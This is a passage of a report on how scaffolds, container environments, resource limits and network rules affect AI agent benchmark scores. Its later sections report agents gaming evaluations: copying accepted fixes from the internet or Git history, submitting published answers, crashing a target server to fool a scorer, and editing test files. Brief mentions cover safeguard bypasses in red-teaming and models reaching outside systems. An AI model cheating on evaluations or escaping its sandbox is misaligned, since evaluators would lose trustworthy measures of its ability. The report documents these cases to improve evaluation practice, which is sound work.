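*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is the most careful comparison. It tested five models in three scaffolds, with predictions registered before data collection. The ReAct scaffold is a standard loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using a tool. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the same model played all three roles, planning the work, carrying it out with tools, and then accepting the answer or sending it back. In the plan-then-execute scaffold, the model wrote a complete plan without tools and was then instructed in a fresh prompt to follow it.

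*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures whether agents can construct an input that makes a real program take a particular branch of its code, a skill useful for finding security flaws. It tested five models in both Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Terminus 2, a generic scaffold. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard covers nine agent benchmarks, each with two or three scaffolds.

| Comparison | Models and scaffolds | Tasks and trials per task | Effect within one model | 95% interval in points |
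|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starace, harder GAIA tasks (Level 2) | 5 models, 3 scaffolds | 86 tasks, 3 trials | Claude Opus 4.7: 56% to 84% (28 points) | 21 to 36 |
| The same, with API errors counted as wrong | 5 models, 3 scaffolds | 86 tasks, 3 trials | Claude Opus 4.7: 56% to 70% (14 points) | 7 to 22 |
| Vats and Golev, Terminal-Bench Pro | 2 models, 3 scaffolds | 50 tasks, 1 trial | MiniMax M2.5: 38% to 46% (8 points) | 0 to 18 |
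| Zhang and colleagues, τ-bench | 3 models, 4 scaffolds | 15 tasks, 1 trial | GPT-4o: 40% to 67% (27 points) | ±34 |
| Shi and colleagues, SWE-Test with feedback | 5 models, 2 scaffolds | 60 tasks, 1 trial | GLM-5.2: 10% to 42% (32 points) | ±15 |
| *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, SWE-bench Verified | 3 models, 3 scaffolds | 100 tasks, 2 trials | GLM-5.1: 53% to 66% (13 points) | ±14 |
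| Holistic Agent Leaderboard, SWE-bench Verified Mini | 2 scaffolds, few models in both | 50 tasks, usually 1 trial | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 34% to 68% (34 points) | ±18 |
| Epoch AI, SWE-bench Verified | Not stated | Not stated | GPT-5: up to 11 points; Kimi K2 Thinking: up to 15 points | Not stated |

The ranges are published intervals. The ± figures are rough calculations from the published scores, using the unpaired formula and treating each task as one trial. Pairing the results by task would probably narrow them. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* is the source for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard scores and also reports a gap of nearly 48 points for OpenAI's o4-mini.

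### Why the sizes disagree

Chance accounts for some of the spread. When Zhang and colleagues reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in an unchanged scaffold on the same 15 tasks, its score rose from 73.3% to 86.7% because it passed two tasks it had failed before. That rise is half the largest gap they found between scaffolds, which was for GPT-4o. It did better with a tool-calling scaffold than with ReAct on six tasks and worse on two, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 29% of the time.

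The small gaps that Vats and Golev found are also uncertain. Their interval for the 8-point gap implies a standard error of about 4.6 points, so their experiment had 80% power only for differences of about 13 points or more and can't rule out a moderate effect. The paper also gives two sets of solved-task counts, which differ by up to two tasks (4 points) for the same model and scaffold.

Some papers report the gap between the best and worst scaffolds. This gap can never be negative, so chance inflates it. For GPT-5.5 on the harder GAIA tasks, Starace gives a gap of 6 points with an interval from 2 to 13. The ordinary paired difference between the same two scaffolds has an interval from −2 to 13, which includes zero, so the evidence that the choice of scaffold affects GPT-5.5 is weak.

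Tasks that are too easy or too hard can also hide a scaffold's effect. On GAIA's easier Level 1 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored between 81% and 84% in all three scaffolds after Starace excluded API errors. No agent that Vats and Golev tested solved either of Terminal-Bench Pro's two system-configuration tasks.

Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. This held on the easier tasks, where the gaps were 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7, but not on the harder tasks, where they were 26, 22 and 28. Epoch AI says that scaffolds matter especially for weaker models, but the GAIA results suggest that this depends on whether the stronger model has room to improve.

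The scaffolds differed more in some experiments than in others. The 34-point gap on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard is between SWE-agent, built for this kind of programming task, and a general-purpose scaffold. In the GAIA experiment, ReAct had a web browser while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so the 28-point gap reflects different tools as well as a different loop. Opus's scores on the two scaffolds with identical tools differed by only 1 point (interval −4 to 7). Haiku's differed by 26 points (17 to 36), which shows that how a scaffold organises the work can greatly affect some models' scores even when the tools are the same.

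The result for Opus is complicated by an error code that Anthropic's API began returning and its client software couldn't read. The error ended some attempts early, but only in the two scaffolds with the search tool. The gap is 14 points if those attempts count as failures and 28 if they are excluded. Excluding them assumes they would have succeeded about as often as the rest, which may be too generous, since attempts that ran into the error could well have been harder than average.

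Time and step limits also differed. Vats and Golev gave agents 15 minutes per task, while Shi and colleagues allowed 24 hours. How much an agent can do in 15 minutes also depends on the hardware. Vats and Golev capped Goose and OpenHands-SDK at 40 turns but could not cap OpenCode, which passed 40 turns in roughly 12% to 29% of trials, depending on the model.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that on long tasks, with models of similar ability, the scaffold often affects the score more than the model does. In its test of three models and three scaffolds, the variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. But the models were chosen to be close together on a leaderboard and the scaffolds were built to differ, so a high ratio was likely from the start. The paper also reports that a pair of models swapped order in six of nine comparisons.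 However, eight of the nine leads between models were 3 points or less, which run-to-run noise could easily produce with two runs of 100 tasks. The changes of 8.5 to 13 points between the minimal and full scaffolds are more convincing.

### The cost of solving a task

Vats and Golev found that the scaffold affected token use far more than success. Including tokens from failed trials, OpenCode used 1.15 million tokens per solved task with Qwen 3.6 Plus and 1.55 million with MiniMax M2.5, while Goose used 28,000 and 37,000 respectively. OpenCode's totals were about 40 times as high, although it took at most about 20% more turns.

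Some of this gap may come from differences in counting. For OpenCode, Vats and Golev added up prompt, output and cached tokens, but for Goose they had to use the single total that Goose reports. With Qwen, that total averages only about 750 tokens per turn, which is surprisingly low for a scaffold that resends the history at every step. They argue that the ratio is sound because it compares totals, but that holds only if both totals include the same things.

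Vats and Golev cite results from Terminal-Bench 2.0 in which Claude Opus 4.5 used about 65 times as many input tokens in one scaffold as in another, with scores 5.7 points apart. In Starace's experiments on the harder GAIA tasks, agents made an average of 22 tool calls with ReAct and six with plan-then-execute, yet four of the five models scored higher with plan-then-execute. After a tool error, agents reached a correct answer 38% of the time with ReAct, 51% with plan-then-execute and 57% with planner-actor-rater, but Starace did not establish why.

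### Does measured safety change too?

Developers often test safety by sending a model questions directly, although many customers will use it inside a scaffold. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, March 2026, figures revised in October) compared direct queries with three scaffolds. Six models answered questions about social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and when to refuse a request. The analysis includes 60,112 answers.

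ReAct and a scaffold that adds a second agent as critic each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points on average, and equivalence tests showed both effects were smaller than 2 points. A map-reduce scaffold, which splits a question among several workers and combines their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points (interval 6.4 to 8.1).

The map-reduce result may reflect the test's question format more than the models' ability. Most questions were multiple choice, but the step that split them up usually dropped the answer options, which left the workers answering open questions. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open versions of the same items moved scores by about 5 to 20 points on most benchmarks. The two versions also used different scorers, which may explain some of that difference.

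The averages also hide opposite changes in individual models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A scaffold that is harmless with one model may therefore be harmful with another.

The small average effects of ReAct and the critic come from fairly simple set-ups. The ReAct agent had a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over its own prompt, and it used a tool in only about a quarter of trials. In most of the other trials, it did little more than answer the question. Gringras's experiment therefore provides little evidence about agents that can send messages, change files or spend money.

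### When more tasks stop helping

If a model's rank depends on the scaffold, adding tasks to a benchmark may not make the ranking more trustworthy. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, October 2026) estimated how much extra tasks can help by fitting mixed-effects models to 30,859 trials from 22 benchmarks, nine of them from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

They divide the variation in results into parts. V_M is the variance of lasting differences between models. V_MT reflects tasks that happen to suit particular models, V_MS reflects scaffolds that suit particular models, and V_e is everything left over. With n_t tasks and n_s scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

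R = V_M / (V_M + V_MT/n_t + V_MS/n_s + V_e/(n_t × n_s))

R is 1 when the ranking reflects only lasting differences between models, and close to 0 when it reflects almost none. A scaffold that helps every model equally doesn't appear in the formula, because it leaves their order unchanged.

Suppose V_M is 1, V_MT is 2, V_MS is 1 and V_e is 3.3. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, R is 0.64. Doubling the number of tasks raises it only to 0.65, and an unlimited number would raise it to 0.67, because V_MS/n_s stays at 0.5 however many tasks there are. Doubling the number of scaffolds instead takes the same number of trials but raises R to 0.77.

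On the nine leaderboard benchmarks, R ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Adding unlimited similar tasks would raise it by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark that already has 300 tasks, R would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. Rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold were much more reliable, with values between 0.935 and 0.994. For those rankings, the fit between model and scaffold is part of what the evaluator wants to measure, so it doesn't count as error. A leaderboard can therefore help someone choose which agent to buy even if it is a poor guide to which model is better.

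Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well the ranking of models in one scaffold would agree with the ranking in another, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. The estimate was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, and 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web. The interval for Online-Mind2Web is wide, from 0.004 to 0.577, because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, the data covered 26 combinations of 24 models and two scaffolds, so nearly every model ran in only one scaffold. The general argument follows from the formula, but the figures for individual benchmarks are rough and apply only if future scaffolds resemble the ones in the data.

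Spreading tasks over several benchmarks can help rank models on agent work in general. Hardy and colleagues project that, for the same total number of tasks, R would rise from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine. They estimate that running 14 tasks from each of the nine would give an R of about 0.71 for $8,144, whereas running all nine in full costs more than $47,000. Someone who only wants a programming agent would gain little, because some of the money would go on testing customer service.

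### Shared or tuned scaffolds

Running every model in the same scaffold prevents a developer from gaining an unfair advantage by putting more work into its own scaffold. Epoch AI suggests using a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent for these comparisons.

A shared scaffold may suit one model better than another. On the harder GAIA tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points with ReAct but led by 4 points with plan-then-execute. Leads of that size on 86 tasks could be partly chance, but Starace's statistical tests are strong evidence that scaffolds affected the five models differently.

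Evaluators could instead tune the scaffold to each model to find out what it can do, but part of any model's lead may then come from the engineers' work on its scaffold. Unequal tuning effort is also a practical problem. According to Starace, the evaluation organisation METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it evaluated and much less on the others.

A model can perform better in another company's scaffold than in its developer's own. Kimi K2.6 solved 17% of the SWE-Test tasks in Kimi Code and 35% in Claude Code. Qwen3.7-Max solved 13% in Qwen Coder and 30% in Claude Code. These results come from one trial on each of about 60 tasks, but the differences are large enough to make the developer's scaffold a doubtful default for measuring a model's best performance.

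In May 2026, OpenAI advised evaluators to choose the set-up according to the claim they want to support. To show what a system can do, they should use the strongest credible scaffold, tools and budget that a capable user would have. If performance is still improving at the largest budget, they should call the result a lower bound. For a controlled comparison, they should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use either one scaffold or a small set chosen in advance. They may also compare separately tuned set-ups, but should label this a comparison of systems.

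Tests of safeguards need a different scaffold, which should match the attacker. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to build a scaffold that kept reusing a successful way around GPT-5.5's safeguards, even after the model had blocked some requests. Single-prompt tests could have missed how effective the method was. OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of a success. If an attack costs $10 per attempt and works 5% of the time, each success costs $200 on average, which an attacker may easily be able to afford.

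OpenAI gives METR's time horizon as an example of a suitable fixed set-up. The time horizon is an estimate of how long the tasks that an AI agent can complete would take a person. METR uses the same tasks, scoring and small group of scaffolds for all the results it reports together. When it enlarged the task set and moved to Inspect, it announced the change and retested models.

This division by purpose settles much of the dispute, since people on each side often want to support different claims. But OpenAI also has a stake in which scaffold evaluators choose. It asks outside evaluators to test its models in Codex at least as a baseline, and suggests Codex's open-source command-line version as a possible shared scaffold for coding. The request makes sense for OpenAI's own models, since their users are likely to work in Codex. Codex looks less neutral as a shared scaffold, because Qwen3.7-Max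 solved 1.7% of the SWE-Test tasks in Codex and 30% in Claude Code. Using several standard scaffolds, which OpenAI also allows, would reduce the risk of favouring one developer.

### The case for compulsory disclosure

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that scores on long agent tasks should not count as valid comparisons of models unless each score comes with a description of its scaffold. It proposes a "Harness Card" that covers the sandbox and budgets, tools, context, retries, logging, checks on the agent's work, and permissions. Evaluators who want to compare models should either keep the scaffold fixed or vary it systematically. Separating the effect of the model from that of the scaffold requires at least two models, each run in the same two scaffolds, with everything else unchanged.

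One objection is that better models will manage their own context and recover from errors, so the problem will disappear. The paper replies that developers have redesigned scaffolds as models improved, rather than removing them. The GAIA results support this reply for hard tasks, where Opus was at least as sensitive to the scaffold as Haiku, but they cover only one generation of models, so they can't establish a trend.

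Others would prefer that everyone use a standard scaffold. The paper accepts fixed scaffolds as one valid method but opposes making them compulsory, because any standard favours some models and would hide improvements in scaffolds. It adds that companies compete on their scaffolds and are unlikely to agree on one. Even with a standard scaffold, evaluators would still need to disclose which version they had used.

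A third objection is that separating a model from its scaffold is artificial because customers use them together. According to the paper, this is right for someone choosing an agent. Testing them together becomes a problem when a company presents the result as evidence that its model is better.

The argument for disclosing scaffolds holds whether or not they matter more than models, which is disputed. Even an 8-point effect would be larger than many of the leads developers advertise, and describing the scaffold takes little effort compared with running the benchmark. Some developers will want to keep parts of a commercial scaffold secret, and OpenAI's list of things to report exempts confidential information.

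Readers can tell from two complete cards that two companies used different set-ups, but not how much of the gap between their scores those set-ups caused. The paper also acknowledges that disclosure doesn't prevent a developer from trying many scaffolds and publishing only the most flattering result. Running both models in at least one common scaffold would give much better evidence about the models. Starace recommends trying at least one alternative scaffold for any headline score, which would usually cost about as much as the original run.

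## Experiments that change the container, its resources or its network access

An agent scaffold sends the model's commands to a sandbox, usually a container, and passes back the output. Two evaluators with the same model and scaffold can still give the agent different library versions, amounts of memory or internet access. In experiments from 2026, such differences changed scores by anywhere from less than 1 to 21 percentage points.

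### From a recipe to a fresh copy

A container starts from an image, a read-only package that holds the operating system's programs, the programming language, the libraries and the code for the task. Evaluators usually build images with Docker, using text files called Dockerfiles that list the steps for building the image. Each step that installs or copies something adds a layer containing the files it changed, and these layers together make up the image.

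The harness begins each trial by starting a container from the image. The software company LogicStar explains that Docker adds a thin writable layer on top of the image and copies a file into that layer before the agent edits it, so the image doesn't change. After the trial, the harness can delete the container and the agent's changes with it, and the next trial starts from the original files.

Suppose an agent gets five attempts at the same bug in one ordinary folder. If the first attempt fixes the bug, the other four have nothing left to fix, and if it deletes a library, the other four may fail. If each attempt runs in a fresh container, the attempts can't affect one another, as the formulas for repeated trials assume.

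Benchmark developers can also use containers to check the task itself. They start a fresh container, apply the reference solution and run the tests. If a solution known to be correct fails, the environment or the tests are faulty, and an agent's correct solution would probably fail too.

### Tags, digests and unpinned packages

Evaluators can refer to a container image by a tag or by a digest. A tag is a label, such as "3.21" or "latest", that the publisher can move to a different image. In an example from Docker's *Building best practices*, the tag "3.21" for Alpine, a small version of Linux, might point to version 3.21.1 today and to 3.21.4 in three months. An evaluator who logs only "latest" therefore has no record of which image the agent used. A digest is a hash computed from the image's contents, so it always identifies the same files.

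The packages that a recipe installs can change in the same way. Compare these two recipes:

```
FROM python:3.12
RUN pip install "asgiref>=3.3.2"
```

```
FROM python:3.12@sha256:<digest>
RUN pip install asgiref==3.3.2
```

A container recipe that specifies an image only by the tag "3.12" and requires asgiref, a library used with Django, at version 3.3.2 or later can produce different environments on different days. The tag may point to a new image, and a newer version of asgiref may be installed. Pinning the exact image and asgiref version fixes both, but if asgiref installs other packages, the recipe has to pin those too. In a post on rebuilding SWE-bench's images, Epoch AI shows that the set-up for one Django task contains a similarly open-ended line, and notes that the benchmark's recipes generally don't pin versions. Two evaluators who build an image from the same recipe a year apart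 may therefore test agents against different library versions.

Even two builds on the same day can differ, because Docker reuses a stored layer when a line of the recipe hasn't changed. A machine with an old stored package list may install an outdated version of a package, while a new machine installs the current one.

Building an image from a recipe also gets harder as the recipe ages. Some SWE-bench tasks date from 2015, and a build fails if a package it needs has moved or disappeared. Epoch AI could not build four of the 2,294 images. The safest remedy is to build each image once and share it, so that other evaluators download identical files. Epoch AI published the 2,290 images it could build, including all 500 for SWE-bench Verified. It cut their total size from 684 to 67 GiB by moving material that many tasks share into common layers. But it released them only under the tag "latest",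 so a careful user should still log the digests.

A pinned image doesn't receive security fixes, which Docker considers a drawback. Missing those fixes matters less for a benchmark task in an isolated container than for a public web server, and an automatic update could change the task's score.

### Limits on processors, memory, time and the network

A program that reaches its processor limit slows down, but one that reaches its memory limit can be killed. Most container systems have two memory settings: a guaranteed allocation, which the machine reserves, and a hard limit, at which it kills the container. Suppose a program normally needs 1.5 GB but briefly needs 2.1 GB while it installs a library. If the guarantee and the hard limit are both 2 GB, the installation fails. With a guarantee of 2 GB and a hard limit of 6 GB, it will probably succeed, as long as other containers on the machine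 aren't using the spare memory.

Time limits can apply to a single command, the agent's whole attempt or the tests run afterwards. Network access ranges from none, to a list of permitted sites, to the open internet.

NVIDIA's *Sandbox Orchestration* suggests running model-written solutions to HumanEval's short programming problems with one processor, 256 MB of memory, a 30-second time limit and no network access. An agent compiling a large program needs far more resources.

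### How four systems package their environments

**SWE-bench** first used conda, which keeps each project's Python packages separate, but results still differed between computers. *Containerized Evaluation Harness* (2024) describes the benchmark's move to Docker. The new harness builds one base image for all tasks, about 60 environment images for groups of tasks with the same Python set-up, and a final image for each task. With the reference solutions applied, 2,289 of the 2,294 tasks passed consistently. An agent could fail the other five even with a correct fix.

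**Terminal-Bench and Harbor.** Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Its team also makes Harbor, in which each task is a folder with the instructions, the container recipe, the tests and a settings file for resources and time limits. Harbor copies the tests into the container at run time. The team says task developers using the older Terminal-Bench format sometimes accidentally put the tests in the image, where an agent could have read them.

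The same Harbor task can run with different resources and time limits, even when every team reports running it as specified. According to Harbor's *Managing Resources*, a task's memory figure can serve as a hard limit, a reservation or both, or it can be ignored. An "auto" setting leaves the choice to the company that runs the containers. These companies also have their own rules. Tensorlake, for example, provides at least two processors and 4,096 MB of memory, so a task that specifies one processor and 2,048 MB gets twice as much of each. Software that runs Harbor tasks inside Inspect ignores the agent's time limit, according to Meridian Labs' *Task Format*.

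*Sandboxing*, the UK AI Security Institute's guide to containers in Inspect, explains that every item gets its own sandbox. The container has no network access when Inspect generates the Docker settings. If the evaluator supplies a settings file, it completely replaces the generated one, and Docker allows outgoing internet connections by default. Someone who adds a file just to set a memory limit can therefore put the agent online by accident.

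NVIDIA's NeMo Evaluator puts whole harnesses, including lm-evaluation-harness and HELM, into containers that NVIDIA says in *Key Features* "guarantee reproducible results". The containers do fix the versions of the harness's own libraries, and dated tags such as "25.10" are much more informative than "latest". But their default settings differ. In the August 2025 versions described in NVIDIA's *Language Model Containers*, the temperature was 0 in one container and 0.6 in another, and the response time limit ranged from 30 to 600 seconds. A reasoning model that needs a minute to answer would fail under the shortest limit. For agent tasks, NeMo Evaluator adds a separate sandbox for each problem, and NVIDIA's SWE-bench example fetches every image by the tag "latest".

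### Terminal-Bench under six resource settings

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported the most direct test of resource limits. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on machines in Google's cloud, the scores didn't match the public leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic had used the benchmark's recommended processing power and memory for each task as both the guaranteed minimum and the hard limit, whereas the leaderboard's provider let containers temporarily exceed the recommended amounts.

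Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit at all, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. Infrastructure errors fell at every step. It gives figures for three of the settings:

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the specified amount (1×) | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times the amount (3×) | 2.1% | about 2 points higher, within noise |
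| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Errors fell significantly between 1× and 3× (p < 0.001), but the score did not change significantly (p = 0.40). The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the settings had no effect. Anthropic found that most agents that crashed at 1× would have failed anyway, so keeping their containers running did little to raise the score.

Above 3×, errors fell by another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4 points. Even if every trial that no longer crashed had succeeded, those trials would account for less than half of the rise. Anthropic attributes the rest to approaches that work only with plenty of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

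One task requires the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some models start by installing the usual Python data science packages. This works with a generous memory limit, but with a tight one the container runs out of memory before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which needs little memory. A tight limit favours this second approach, while a generous one also rewards agents that use heavy tools well. Either can be a reasonable test, but a leaderboard that includes scores from both should label each score with its memory limit.

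Anthropic doesn't report how many trials it ran in the first experiment. It saw the same direction of effect in several of its own models, though the size of the effect varied. It has not tested other companies' models rigorously. A second experiment, on 227 SWE-bench problems with ten trials each, found a smaller effect. Scores rose steadily with memory, but were only 1.54 points higher at five times the baseline. If the agent varied between runs as much as the agents in Bjarnason and colleagues' study, the standard error of that difference would be about 1 point, so the effect is plausible but not well established.

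Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify a guaranteed resource allocation and a higher hard limit for every task. The limit should be high enough to prevent accidental crashes, but low enough that scores at the guarantee and at the limit differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it suggests a hard limit of three times the specified amount. Harbor's settings file has only one memory figure per task, so its policy of using that figure as both the guarantee and the limit recreates the strict condition that caused the crashes.

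With few trials, almost any two settings will look alike in the noise test, and a p-value of 0.40 doesn't prove that the effect is zero. An equivalence test like the one Ku used for prompts would be better.

Anthropic advises leaderboard readers to be sceptical of gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations. This rule of thumb is based mainly on one benchmark and may be too lenient for small ones. Anthropic puts ordinary statistical intervals at 1 to 2 points, but an interval of ±2 points at a score of 70% requires about 2,000 independent marks, and few agent benchmarks have that many tasks. Infrastructure differences add to the sampling error, so even a gap of 5 points between two companies' own results may mean little.

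Infrastructure problems can also remove tasks from the score, as when OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks. If a model solved 334 of the 477, its published score would be 70%, but its score on all 500 could be anything from 66.8% to 71.4%.

Epoch AI thinks the environment usually affects scores much less than the scaffold does, unless the environment is broken or lets agents cheat on many tasks. Anthropic's results at moderate settings fit this, since a 2-point effect is much smaller than most of the scaffold effects in the previous section.

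### When the answer is online

Coding benchmarks often use real bugs that developers have since fixed, so the fixed code is on the public internet. It may also be inside the container, because SWE-bench's recipes copied a project's full Git history and then returned the files to their state before the fix. Epoch AI warned that an agent might access later changes in that history. It thought this was unlikely to be a problem with the models of the time but could be one with future models.

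In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes a 2026 test by Cursor, which sells a coding agent and its own model, Composer. Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, at its maximum reasoning setting, on SWE-bench Pro, without knowing which attempts had passed. The agent found the accepted fix or the corrected file online and reproduced it almost word for word in 57% of attempts, and took the fix from the Git history in another 9%. Of the successful attempts, 63% had retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

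The age of an image can prompt an agent to search for an existing solution. In a task from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, the agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in the program jq. The attempt failed because the image contained a later version of jq without the bug. The agent inferred that someone had already fixed the bug and searched for the fix.

Cursor then replaced each project's history with a single entry, restoring the original only for scoring. It also blocked all network access except to a list of sites that supply packages.

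| Benchmark and model | Standard environment | Sealed environment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro, Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, GPT-5.5 (extra high) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
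| SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

With one trial on each of 731 tasks, the 14-point fall would have a 95% interval of about ±4 points, so chance can't explain it. The sealed environment also changes the apparent rate of progress. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by 15 points in the standard environment but only 6 in the sealed one.

The 63% figure apparently overstates how often Opus 4.8 needed the fixes it retrieved. Successes with a retrieved fix made up about 55 of its 87 points on SWE-bench Pro. If it had been unable to solve any of those tasks itself, its score in the sealed run would have fallen to about 32%. The score fell only to 73%, so the model could apparently solve around three quarters of those tasks without the fix, assuming that the whole loss came from them. Measuring how often an agent that copies an answer could have found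 one itself requires the sealed run.

The difference in scores between environments is also an imperfect measure of cheating. Cutting off the internet can lower an honest agent's score by removing documentation that a programmer would normally consult, and a model in a sealed container can still use fixes it remembers from training. The prompt also matters, as Jain reports more attempts to retrieve answers when Cursor instructed the model to keep working without stopping.

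Cursor has an interest in casting doubt on public benchmarks and rival models, because it competes with Anthropic and OpenAI in coding agents and Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench. But Cursor's own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, which makes the result harder to dismiss as marketing. Jain also says that Cursor's copies of the images predated a SWE-bench correction that removes later history. That correction doesn't close the internet route, which was by far the more common of the two.

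### NIST's account of cheating

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, had searched its own evaluation logs for similar behaviour in 2025. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented the task, in a way that undermines the measurement. The definition doesn't depend on whether the model broke a stated rule or understood that it was doing anything wrong.

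CAISI distinguishes solution contamination, where the agent finds information that reveals the answer, from grader gaming, where it satisfies the scorer without doing the task. In Cybench, a set of security puzzles whose answer is a secret string, GPT-5 found published walkthroughs online and submitted the string from one of them. CAISI also found that a configuration file inside the environment contained the answer to another puzzle, so an agent could have cheated without network access. In a test of whether agents can exploit a particular software flaw, GPT-4o instead flooded the target server with random data until it stopped responding, and the scorer accepted this as a success.

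Successful cheating was rare in these logs, accounting for at least 0.3% of attempts on Cybench, 0.3% on SWE-bench Verified (counting both types) and 4.8% on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, the test of software flaws. Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common. Several models edited SWE-bench's test files, for example, but the scorer restores those files before it runs them.

Cursor's 63% differs sharply from CAISI's figures, but the two studies used different benchmarks, prompts and ways of detecting cheating. CAISI's figures are also lower bounds and come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Newer models probably explain part of the gap, since Cursor found almost no difference between environments for Opus 4.6 but a large one for Opus 4.8. However, GPT-5.5's loss was no larger than GPT-5.4's, so newer models don't always depend more on retrieved answers. In a 2026 test of five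 leading models on security tasks, all five tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how the centre changed its evaluations. Most of the internet use in its logs was for installing packages, which an evaluator can do in advance, so its coding evaluations now run fully offline. Its security evaluations allow package installation and access to a list of approved sites, because agents had legitimate reasons to consult references. CAISI also rewrote its prompts to state the rules, since it had never told models not to look up Cybench answers.

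Access to package sites can let an agent download the solution to a coding benchmark task. CAISI caught o3 installing the newest version of the library it was supposed to repair and reading the corrected code. Cursor's sealed environment still allowed package downloads, so it may not have prevented this. A fully offline container does, but its image must already hold everything an agent legitimately needs. As a partial compromise, Harbor's *Network Policy* lets the evaluator, with some providers, keep the agent offline and open the network only while the tests run.

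Evaluators can't compare scores without knowing which rule on internet access applied. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't specify a rule, so CAISI discovered the difference from records that other evaluators had published. Inspect's version now blocks internet access by default (UK AISI, *SWE-bench Verified*).

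### When evaluators use a virtual machine

An ordinary container shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with its host machine. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, as the University of Cambridge notes in its guidance on AI agents. A program that exploits a flaw in the shared kernel might escape from a container, but to escape from a virtual machine it would also have to break through the software that separates the virtual machine from the host. Virtual machines usually take longer to start and use more memory, so evaluators tend to reserve them for riskier work or tasks that need a complete operating system.

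UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* offers Docker for getting started, Kubernetes for running many containers across several machines, and virtual machines for high-risk evaluations. It advises evaluators to decide separately which tools the model gets, how strongly to protect the host machine, and what the agent can reach over the network. For example, a virtual machine with open internet access protects the host well but doesn't stop an agent from looking up the answer.

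In mid-2026, several developers disclosed that models under test had reached outside systems (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Isolation therefore also protects people who have no part in the evaluation.

### What a container cannot fix

A commercial model runs on its provider's computers, so pinning every file in the container doesn't stop the provider from changing the serving software. The container's network rule also applies only inside the container. In Inspect, a web search tool works even when the container is offline, because the search runs outside it. Evaluators should check the agent's list of tools as well as the container's settings before reporting "no internet access".

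Live websites change too. If the task is to find the cheapest flight on a route, the right answer may differ tomorrow, and the site may have moved its search box or started to block automated visitors. Evaluators can put a copy of a website or application inside the sandbox, much as SaaS-Bench starts its business software from an identical state for every trial. This makes the task repeatable, but an agent that does well on the copy may still struggle with the real site.

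An image also doesn't control how fast the hardware runs. Suppose an agent has 15 minutes for a task, makes 40 requests to the model and spends five minutes running commands. If each response takes 10 seconds, it finishes in under 12 minutes. If each takes 20 seconds because the provider is busy, it needs more than 18 minutes and fails. Anthropic has noticed scores changing with the time of day and suspects this kind of delay, but it hasn't measured the effect. For public results, it suggests running the evaluation at several times of day and on several days.

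The evaluator's own machine can cause similar delays. SWE-bench's developers advise against running 28 or more containers at once, however many processors the machine has, because too many slow the evaluation down. They also warn that tasks may run much more slowly on Arm processors, which many newer laptops use. Hardware speed affects a limit on steps or tokens less than a time limit. If a time limit is unavoidable, the evaluator can report how many trials reached it. If almost none did, slow hardware is unlikely to have lowered the agent's score much.

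## Comparisons and audits of scorers

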